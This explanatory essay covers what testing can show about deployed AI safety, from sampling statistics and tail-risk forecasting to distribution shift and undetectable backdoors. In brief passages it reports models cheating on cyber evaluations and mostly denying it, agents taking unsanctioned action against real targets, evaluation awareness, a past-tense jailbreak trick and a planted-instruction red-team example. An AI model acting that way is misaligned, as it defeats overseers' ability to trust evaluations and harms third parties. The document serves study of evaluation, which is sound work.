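# What testing and inspection can and cannot show about the safety of deployed AI systems

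## Tests, inspections and the claim that a system is safe

Companies that develop artificial intelligence test their systems before release, and some outside organisations and governments test them too. The results help people decide whether to release a system, whether to buy it and what limits to put on its use. Most of these systems are built on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text and computer code. With suitable software around it, the model can also take actions such as sending a message or changing a record. No programmer wrote the model's behaviour rule by rule, so people find out what it does largely by trying it.

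An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, scored from its outputs or actions. An inspection examines something other than test outputs: the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what it produces), its internal activations (the values it computes while producing an output), its written reasoning, the records of its training, or the practices of the company that made it. Examiners choose the conditions for both, but the claim that a system is safe is mostly about conditions no examiner chose, so that claim has to be inferred from the results.

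Suppose a software firm builds a referral agent on another developer's language model. The agent reads a family doctor's letter and the patient's record, picks a clinic and sets the urgency of the appointment. It completes 3,000 test cases without a serious error, such as sending a patient with signs of cancer to the routine queue. A hospital then uses it for 10,000 cases a day. The test included less than a third as many cases as the agent handles in a day, and the small number of cases is only one of the difficulties.

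### What the test is a test of

The developer can test the model alone by giving it questions and scoring the answers. The software firm can test the system, which is the model together with its harness. A harness is the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and instructions (many researchers say "scaffold"). The referral agent's harness includes the link to patient records, the booking tool and the standing instructions about which clinic takes which patients. The hospital is the deployer, an organisation that puts a system built on another company's model into use. It can test the system among its users. Those users include clerks who may or may not check the agent's choices, and doctors who may learn which phrases in a letter produce an early appointment.

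A wider test comes closer to answering the hospital's question, but its results are noisier. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that moving from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation that affect the final result. She thinks researchers have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI well.

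The model itself also changes. Developers save many versions, called checkpoints, during training, and the checkpoint a tester receives may differ from the one customers get. Developers also use new models for their own coding and research before releasing them, a practice known as internal deployment, so a test just before public release can come after the first real use.

### Who does the testing

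The developer has white-box access to a system, which includes its weights, activations and training data. Outsiders often have only black-box access, which means they can provide inputs and observe outputs. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download their weights.

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its practices. NPR describes several nonprofits that do this, including METR, SecureBio (which tests what models can do in biology) and Palisade Research. The head of Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent checks, estimates that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide. Most work from outside the company, but in an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get access to the developer's internal systems, staff and documents. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in September 2026.

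Governments also test AI systems themselves. In the UK, this is done by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) says AISI has the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body. The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI also tests released models, including the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to NIST.

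CAISI has since become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, and as of November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

Government testers can examine unreleased models only when developers provide them. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. But by December AISI had published results on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

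### Four kinds of test, and inspection

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring method, used to compare models. DualChem, which Scale AI developed with CAISSI, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that roughly 30 models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best about 67%. Models that identified a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most scenarios. Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them could score well from memory.

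Red teaming is less fixed, because people or automated systems play the attacker and adjust their attempts to whatever the target does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites the simple trick of putting a harmful request into the past tense. A model that refuses to explain how to make something may explain how people used to make it. A red team at the hospital might hide an instruction in a referral letter telling the agent to mark the patient as urgent.

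Capability means the most a system can do. A capability test depends on elicitation, the effort that testers spend on prompts, tools and further training to bring the capability out. One recent test, AISI's Zero Energy, is a cyber range, a simulated company network on which an AI agent attempts a full attack. The agent had to recover the administrator's password hash for the research part of the network, and AISI had not deliberately added a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

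Twelve successes show that GPT-6.2 Astra can do the task, and AISI treats the result as a minimum. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence, because they show only that it did not succeed with that harness and budget. Elsewhere, AISI found that raising the usual caps on computing power changes the capability that a test measures.

Propensity is what a system tends to do unprompted. In July 2026 AISI looked for models cheating on cyber tasks by scoring in ways the tasks were not meant to allow. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. This also makes the capability scores less reliable, because a high score may come from a loophole.

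Inspection addresses questions that counting a model's actions cannot answer, such as why it took them. In a routine exercise in which AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 runs in total, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The number of runs in which that happened is an evaluation result. In October AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which goes through software that others rely on. The reason matters for predicting what a model will do and for choosing a remedy. A model that mistook real targets for part of the exercise needs a different remedy from one that recognised the boundary and crossed it, yet both could leave identical records of action.

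### From "it passed" to "it is safe in use"

Even if the referral agent has passed, concluding that it is safe at the hospital requires five further steps.

1. From the cases sampled to all similar cases. The agent made no serious error in 3,000 cases, so it hardly ever makes one in cases of that kind. The step fails if the error is rare enough to slip past the sample: one that strikes once in 5,000 cases has a better than even chance of never appearing in 3,000 tests, and at 10,000 cases a day it would turn up about twice a day.
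2. From test conditions to conditions of use. The test letters resembled the letters that will arrive. The step fails under distribution shift, a difference between the mix of situations in the test and the mix in use, as when the test letters were complete and typed and the real ones include poor scans with a page missing.
3. From the model to the whole system. The developer's model scored well on medical questions, so the agent built on it will handle referrals well. The step fails when the fault lies outside the model, for instance in a booking tool that drops the urgency mark.
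4. From behaviour under test to behaviour when not tested. What the agent did in front of examiners is what it does on an ordinary night shift. The step fails if the model has evaluation awareness, a recognition (stated or internal) that it is probably being tested, and acts differently because of it.
5. From today's version to later versions and uses. The agent that passed in March is the agent at work in November. The step fails when the developer updates the model, or the hospital extends the agent to children's referrals, and nobody repeats the tests.

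The conclusion depends on all five steps. If each has a 90% chance of holding, and the steps are independent, the chance that all five hold is only 59%. In practice the weaknesses overlap, because a hurried test tends to be weak in several places at once, so the combined chance is somewhat higher. Even so, small doubts about assumptions that each look reasonable can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

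Most of these gaps also appeared in Zero Energy, although the worrying result there was a success, and the question was whether it would carry over to real networks. Help Net Security lists AISI's caveats. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team and no incident response. It also had no cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' networks. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The range was still harder than its predecessors, which, as AISI acknowledged, lacked defensive tooling and any penalty for setting off an alert.

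AISI also ran the models with their safeguards off, so it tested the models rather than the products the public uses. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports OpenAI's reply that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version came with stricter protections. This is a fair objection to treating the result as a description of the public product, but it does not change the finding about what the model can do without protections. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre interpreted the test sensibly. It said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but that it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own.

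In April 2026 AISI described placing an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sealed test environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the research. The agent could therefore find the information it would need to behave differently under observation, but the test does not establish that its behaviour changed.

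Bengio and colleagues call the overall distance between results before release and performance in the real world the "evaluation gap".

### "No evidence of danger" and "evidence of safety"

After 3,000 clean cases, the hospital can say that it found nothing wrong, which is different from showing that the agent is safe. The forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* illustrates the difference with a metal rod. Engineers rate a rod to bear a certain load for a set time within a given temperature range. A rod can fail that standard, so passing it is informative. The post argues that language models have no comparable specification of what they must and must not do or where people may use them, and that without one it is meaningless to speak of verifying their safety.

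Several replies partly succeed. One is that a rod is equally strong whether or not anyone has written a standard for it, so a missing standard limits only what people know about the rod. Another is that there are no unsafe models, "only unsafe applications of that model", which is a stronger form of the step from model to system. A third concerns the research group ARC's failed attempt to get dangerous behaviour out of GPT-4. The argument is that people can recognise some kinds of danger without a written standard, and the easier such behaviour was to produce, the more likely ARC was to produce it. ARC's failure is therefore some evidence that the behaviour is hard to produce.

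The post's author ends up with a narrower claim: nobody can call a system safe in some respect without being able to say what being unsafe in that respect would be. This seems right, and it is compatible with the reply about ARC. A search that finds nothing counts as evidence in proportion to its chance of finding the danger had the danger been there. Let *p* be the probability, before testing, that the agent has some particular flaw, and *d* the probability that the test would reveal the flaw if it existed. If the test never raises a false alarm, the probability of the flaw after a clean result is

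$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent mishandles patients whose records are in two languages. If the 3,000 cases include plenty of such patients and have a 90% chance of exposing the flaw if it exists, a clean result lowers the hospital's estimate to about 2.4%. If they include almost none and have only a 10% chance of exposing it, the estimate falls to about 18%. A report that the test found nothing wrong would be true in both cases. A red team's clean result can easily be the weaker kind of evidence. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not imply that the risks are low, because flaws often escape detection, particularly when the team has limited access or resources.

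So evidence of safety has to concern a specific harm in a specific setting, and it has to come from a test that would probably have caught that harm. Car safety has a developed system for producing such evidence. According to ABC News, the US road safety agency crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. The nearest equivalent for AI is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The hospital's safety case would have to define a serious error and specify which patients the 3,000 cases represent, who checks the agent's choices, and which changes to the model or its use require new tests. Specifying when to retest is part of lifecycle governance, the duties and controls that run from development through release, monitoring, change and withdrawal.

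Some positive claims about safety are suitably specific. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative outside the settings of the test. He also thinks there is "pretty strong evidence" that current AIs, when they game a task, are not doing it to pursue a very long-term goal beyond that task. His claim covers one danger and only current systems, and it does not address whether a referral agent will overlook a cancer.

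## How many tests it takes to show that a failure is rare

Of the five steps from a passed test to safety in use, statistics can best handle the step from the sampled cases to all similar cases. To look at this step alone, we assume that the hospital drew its 3,000 test cases at random from the same mix of letters the referral agent will receive. We also assume that the results are independent and that whoever marked the test recognised every serious error.

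Let *p* be the probability that the agent makes a serious error on one case. The chance of a clean run over *n* cases is then $(1-p)^n$. The larger *p* is, the more surprising a clean run would be, and the conventional cut-off is the value of *p* at which a clean run has only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small *p*, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

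$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit on the error rate with 95% confidence, meaning that an agent with a higher rate would have made at least one error in more than 95% of such tests. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The hospital's limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At 10,000 cases a day, an error rate at that limit would mean about 10 serious errors a day. The agent's actual rate may be much lower, but 3,000 cases without a serious error are too few to show that.

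Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on what the hospital compares it with. If its clerks now misdirect one urgent patient in 500, the test is already big enough to show that the agent does better. If the hospital wants at most one serious error a year, it needs about 11 million clean cases, which is three years of its own workload. Because the limit is 3/*n*, a target of at most one error in any period takes three times that period's cases, all clean. If the agent makes one error during the test, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so supporting the same 0.1% would take 4,700 cases.

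### Software that lives depend on

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems such as aircraft and reactor controls, where the requirement can be a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Seeing one failure would take about 1.14 million years of testing with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

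Copies of a language model are easy to make, and a test can run far faster than real use, so testing could take less time. Butler and Finelli accept part of this argument. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. But they add that somebody also has to determine whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than running the program. Checking the answers is the hospital's main constraint. It could run the agent on 11 million letters fairly quickly, but it would need 11 million letters for which doctors had already settled the right referral.

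Butler and Finelli also reject the shortcut of extrapolating from how much a program improves as its bugs are fixed. In one experiment they cite, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to about 0.0008 after six. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

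The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than it predicted. For a highly reliable system, testing can't confirm the assumption, because shared failures are too rare to observe. A hospital that used a second language model to check the first would face the same problem if both models tended to fail on the same letters.

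Littlewood and Strigini reached a parallel conclusion in the same year. As Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, restates it, a system that has run for some number of hours without failure has only a 50:50 chance of running for the same number again. The reasoning is short. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate, treating all rates as equally plausible. After *t* clean hours, the probability of *s* more clean hours works out at

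$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

which is one half when *s* equals *t*. Counting cases instead of hours, the agent's 3,000 clean tests give it about a 23% chance of getting through its first day of 10,000 cases without a serious error. This is gloomier than many people would be about a well-made product, because it gives no credit to anything known before the test.

Littlewood also argues that after a repair, the cautious course is to treat the program as new and start counting again from zero, because a fix can introduce a new fault that the earlier record would not reveal. A developer that updates its model every few months would then lose most of its accumulated evidence.

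Testing can still show that a system meets a modest target. Littlewood calculates that about 4,600 trials without a failure give 99% confidence that a safety system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and that once in 10,000 takes 46,000 trials. Engineers ran a test on the larger scale on the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Littlewood limits his claim to what anyone can demonstrate before a system is used, because some systems, including recent airliners, turned out to be extremely reliable in service.

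He describes one design that stretches the evidence further. A complicated main system has a backup simple enough that engineers might prove it correct. In the worst case, an imperfect backup fails exactly when the main system does. If main-system failures are independent of whether the backup is perfect, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{main system fails}) \times P(\text{backup is imperfect})$$

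If a main system fails once in 10,000 demands and its backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the pair supports a claim of one failure in a million demands, which no feasible test could show directly. As a backup, the hospital could add a simple rule that sends every letter carrying the code for suspected cancer to the urgent queue, whatever the agent chose. The rule would do nothing for a letter without the code.

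### The self-driving car calculation

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same arithmetic to cars. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013 crashes killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx \frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

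without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015, less than half of one per cent of the distance.

That is the best case, because it supposes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also worked out how far the cars would have to drive to measure their failure rate, or to show an improvement on human drivers:

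| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate no higher than this, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate 20% below human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

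The distances in the second row are so long because estimating a rate to within 20% requires about 96 events, and a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to cause that many deaths. A safer fleet would have to drive even farther for an equally precise estimate.

Counting a milder, more common outcome takes fewer tests, as the table suggests. A few million miles are enough to learn something useful about injuries. Injury counts help with estimating deaths only if the causes of minor crashes also cause fatal ones, and the crash data cannot show whether they do. The hospital would face the same question if it tracked referrals to a slightly wrong clinic as a proxy for missed cancers.

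Kalra and Paddock conclude that road tests alone cannot show that a self-driving car is safe before its release. They recommend supplementing road tests with simulation and other methods, running pilot studies, and updating regulation as evidence comes in.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, object that calculations like this one ignore everything known before road testing begins, such as what engineers have learned from examining the design and running simulations. Bayesian statistics can combine such knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people could justify all those probabilities, and choosing them carelessly can make the result far too optimistic.

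Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks for much less. The assessor states a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is no worse than some ambitious engineering goal $\varepsilon$. Many different sets of beliefs fit that one statement, and the method uses whichever gives the most pessimistic result. Let *b* be the rate that the system has to beat. In the worst case, a good system only just meets the goal, and a bad one is only just worse than *b*, which makes it as hard as possible to catch. After *n* clean tests, the confidence that the failure rate is below *b* is at least

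$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

Suppose the hospital wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and the engineering goal was 0.01%. If it was 90% confident beforehand that the agent met the goal, about 830 clean cases are enough. At 75% prior confidence it needs about 2,050, and at 50% about 3,270, slightly more than the roughly 3,000 required by the rule of three. For the cars, 90% prior confidence that they are about a hundred times safer than human drivers reduces the required distance from 275 million miles to roughly 70 million, which would still take the fleet of a hundred over three years to drive.

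Most of the reduction in testing therefore comes from the prior confidence, which has to be justified. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts that the method could bring testing down to a feasible level when confidence is already relatively high. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which extends the method, notes that most of the established ways of gaining assurance before a test don't work for machine learning. This makes the referral agent a hard case, because nobody can read through a language model's rules and become 90% sure that it makes fewer than one serious error in 10,000 letters.

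The basic method also assumes that tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens when the assessor doubts this. In one example, the assessor begins 75% confident that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants assurance that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor allows for some clustering of failures, confidence rises as tests without a failure accumulate, then peaks and begins to fall.

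The fall occurs because even a good system has a small chance of failing on each new test, so a very long clean run becomes slightly surprising. If outcomes are perfectly linked, however, one success guarantees the next, and a clean run of any length is unsurprising. A longer run is therefore stronger evidence that outcomes are linked, in which case the system may still be unreliable. Salako and Zhao mention more ordinary causes of a suspiciously clean record, such as tests that are too easy or marking that misses failures. The fall disappears if the assessor is confident beforehand that the system contains no faults, which is conceivable for a simple reactor protection system but hardly for a language model.

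### Forecasting failures from near misses

The methods so far record each test as a pass or a fail. Testing a language model can provide more information than that, because the model usually chooses its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. The agent may handle a letter correctly once but mishandle the same letter on one attempt in 200.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) base their forecasts on a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a sampled output shows the behaviour in question. Two queries can both produce safe answers in a test even though one has an elicitation probability of 1% and the other has one of one in a billion. Most of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the forecast has to predict those probabilities.

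The procedure starts with an estimate of the elicitation probability *p* for each test query. Jones and colleagues convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with *p* and spreads out the extremes. They keep the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score above it:

$$\ln(\text{fraction of queries scoring above } \psi) = a\psi + c$$

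To forecast the worst of 90,000 queries, they extend the line to the point where the fraction is 1 in 90,000 and convert the score back into a probability. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three known patterns, one of which gives a straight line here. They assume that language models follow this pattern and test the assumption in their experiments.

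In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote up to 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful information on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The method's misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time when it used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000.

Across all the sizes of test and deployment, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, an improvement on the 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores, but a developer who treated it as a ceiling would still have been wrong about one time in three. The average miss was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that were not within a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the large misses probably concerned tiny probabilities,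 since the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

Small probabilities still add up. If each of a day's 10,000 letters has a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one such error that day is 63%. Jones and colleagues found the same effect in their misuse experiments, where the overall risk could be high even when no individual query had a high probability of eliciting harmful output.

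With this method, the hospital could learn more from each marked letter. It could run the agent several hundred times on each of its 3,000 letters and look for those the agent sometimes gets wrong, without asking doctors to settle any more referrals. These repeated runs require more computing. To reduce the computing needed, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which undercounts harmful outputs because the same information can be conveyed in many other ways. In a smaller check with repeated sampling, predictions of whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

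Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, address the large number of tests required. They first show that checking one answer per request can miss harmful behavior. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 samples per request, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

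Taking 10,000 samples for every query is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an old technique for rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a chosen direction to its internal activations, then draw answers from that version, where harmful ones are common. They then weight each answer by how much less (or more) likely the original model was to produce it:

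$$\text{estimated risk} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here *k* is the number of sampled answers, $p(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are the probabilities of answer $x_i$ under the original and unsafe models, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. This method matched the estimates from plain repeated sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to measure a probability near one in 10,000.

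Angell and colleagues then used risk estimates from 30% of a set of reworded requests to predict the worst risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. The test was fairly easy, because they split the set at random and it had 25 rewordings of each request, so versions of nearly every request would have been in both parts.

The method requires the model's weights, so an outside evaluator with black-box access could not use it. The experiments covered single questions put to models that answer without written reasoning. Angell and colleagues leave to future work the extension to agents that take many steps, such as one that reads records and books appointments.

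### What has to stay the same

Every calculation here depends on serious errors being marked correctly. If the hospital's checkers catch only half of them, 3,000 cases with no errors found are compatible with up to 20 serious errors a day instead of 10. Angell and colleagues used language models as judges, and acknowledge that these judges make mistakes and might miss harm produced by a sufficiently capable misaligned system.

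The deployed system also has to be the same one that was tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires testing on the same version of the software, and some fresh road testing for each new version, because reliability does not always improve from one version to the next.

Above all, the rule of three and the forecasts both depend on the mix of cases staying the same. After a distribution shift, a larger sample from the old mix would not make them reliable again. Even small changes can matter. In Angell and colleagues' tests, a plain paraphrase of one hostile question raised the model Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to about 1 in 700. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, but warn that attackers adjust to the model and that users take it into new settings.

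## Why a test says little about conditions it did not sample

The rule of three gave the hospital an upper limit of 0.1% on the referral agent's rate of serious errors, as long as the letters in use came from the same mix as the letters in the test. Suppose one in 100,000 letters in that mix was in a new electronic format, and the agent overlooks the urgency mark on every such letter. On the old mix, it would make a serious error about once in ten days, which is within the limit. After the agent goes live, several local practices switch to the software that produces this format, and 5% of letters arrive in it. The agent then makes 500 serious errors a day, 50 times as many as the limit allows.

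### A condition that is rare in tests and common in use

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves a theorem about a condition that is rarer in tests than in use. An input meets the condition with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in tests and at least $\delta$ in use, where $\delta > \varepsilon$. The tester may have either a safe model, which behaves well on every input, or an unsafe one, which gives the same answers as the safe model except when the condition holds. Let *L* be the difference between the unsafe model's average loss when the condition holds and when it doesn't, on a scale from 0 to 1.

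A tester with black-box access runs *m* random cases from the test mix and then estimates the model's average loss in use. Whatever rule the tester follows, for at least one of the two models the expected error of that estimate is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

All *m* test cases miss the condition with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, and when they do, both models give the same answers. The tester then can do no better than a coin toss at telling them apart. The two models' losses in use differ by at least $\delta L$. An estimate at or above the midpoint between those losses is off by at least half the gap if the model is safe, and an estimate below it is off by more than half the gap if the model is unsafe. The estimate is therefore on the wrong side half the time, and is then off by at least half the gap, which gives the factor of one quarter.

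For the hospital, $\varepsilon$ is 1/100,000, $\delta$ is 5%, *L* is 1 and *m* is 3,000. The worst-case expected error is then at least about 1.2 percentage points, or 120 serious errors a day. This bound understates the problem. If the test gives no evidence of which agent the hospital has, an estimate of 2.5% is off by 2.5 points for either agent, and any other estimate is further off for one of them. A slightly more careful version of the argument therefore doubles the bound.

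More testing helps very slowly. The hospital's 3,000 cases have about a 3% chance of including a letter in the new format. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of including one takes about $3/\varepsilon$ random tests, or 300,000. Even then, finding one might not alert the hospital to the risk, because one error in 300,000 letters looks like an excellent record and the test would contain no information about how common the format would become.

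If the hospital instead drew its letters from real use after the practices had switched, about 60 would give it the same 95% chance.

### Testers who choose their questions, and secrets they cannot guess

A red team doesn't sample at random, so the first theorem doesn't apply to it. Srivastava has a second one for testers who choose each question in the light of the earlier answers. In the worst case their expected error is still at least

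$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

This bound is much weaker than the earlier one because it contains $\varepsilon$ in place of $\delta$. With the hospital's numbers, it comes to about one serious error every six weeks. It therefore gives no reason to think that a red team would miss a fault affecting 5% of letters, and Srivastava acknowledges that the argument cannot produce a large gap between tests and use. The argument does establish that ingenuity does not help testers find some conditions, because *m* well-chosen questions still have at most an $m\varepsilon$ chance of finding them. A new file format is hardly one of these conditions, since a competent red team would try one early.

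The gap is large again if we assume, as in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret. Srivastava proves that, under this assumption, there are models for which every case in use meets the dangerous condition, yet no efficient tester without the secret can tell the safe model from the unsafe one noticeably better than by guessing. The theorem also requires that the tester cannot compute the function, because a tester who could would find the condition at once.

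A dishonest trainer can give a model a backdoor, a mechanism that lets whoever holds a key change the model's output by slightly altering the input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a trainer can do this to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so that nobody who can only query the model can feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the version without the backdoor. A bank that bought such a model to approve loans could check its accuracy on past applicants without learning anything about the backdoor.

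Their other theorem covers white-box access. For certain simple training methods, no efficient examiner can tell the backdoored model from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. Both theorems rest on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and the white-box theorem does not extend to the way developers train language models. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that defenders can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it, depending on the properties of the model's task.

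### Which of these conditions ordinary systems meet

All of these are worst-case results, and Srivastava says they do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. His paper is also a single-author preprint with some flaws. In one proof, he finds partway through that the constant he meant to confirm is too small, and he substitutes a larger one. A proposition meant to extend the theorem about adaptive testers gives a bound of zero in the case where it should match that theorem. Neither problem affects the theorem about random tests, which a patient reader can check by hand.

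*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), an older and independent paper, supports the general point with a proof that nobody can estimate a model's accuracy in a new setting without assuming something about how the setting has changed. Suppose the hospital notices that twice as many letters mention weight loss. More patients may have cancer, in which case each such letter is more likely than before to concern a patient with cancer. Or the hospital may have taken on a district where weight loss is common, and that likelihood is unchanged. An agent that tends to send these letters to the routine queue does more harm in the first situation, but the hospital cannot tell from the letters alone which situation it is in.

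Related theorems deal with training a model on one mix of data for use on another. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), such a model can be wrong more than half the time even when the right answer for each input stays the same and the two sets of inputs look alike by a standard measure. This can happen when no single model of the same type would do well on both mixes.

The central condition is that something rare in tests becomes common in use, and ordinary systems can meet it without a secret trigger. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car tested mostly on clear roads and bought by someone who lives where it snows. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they already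 thought cancerous. In use, nobody would have drawn the marks yet, because the model would be helping to make that judgement.

The size of everyday shifts has to be measured. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) ran 19 open-source models on 12 datasets of dated examples, including medical questions, patents and legal citations. They used each model's score on one year's examples to predict its score on a later year's, and the predictions worsened steadily as the gap grew. Most benchmarks pool all the earlier years, but predicting from the latest year alone cut the average error by about a third compared with pooling.

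The direction of the change was harder to predict. For two versions of GPT-5.6, scores fell over the years on a test of predicting scientific citations and rose on questions about the news. A hospital therefore could not correct for the change by assuming that old results always overstate the agent's performance. But the deterioration was gradual, with no sudden drop from perfect to useless.

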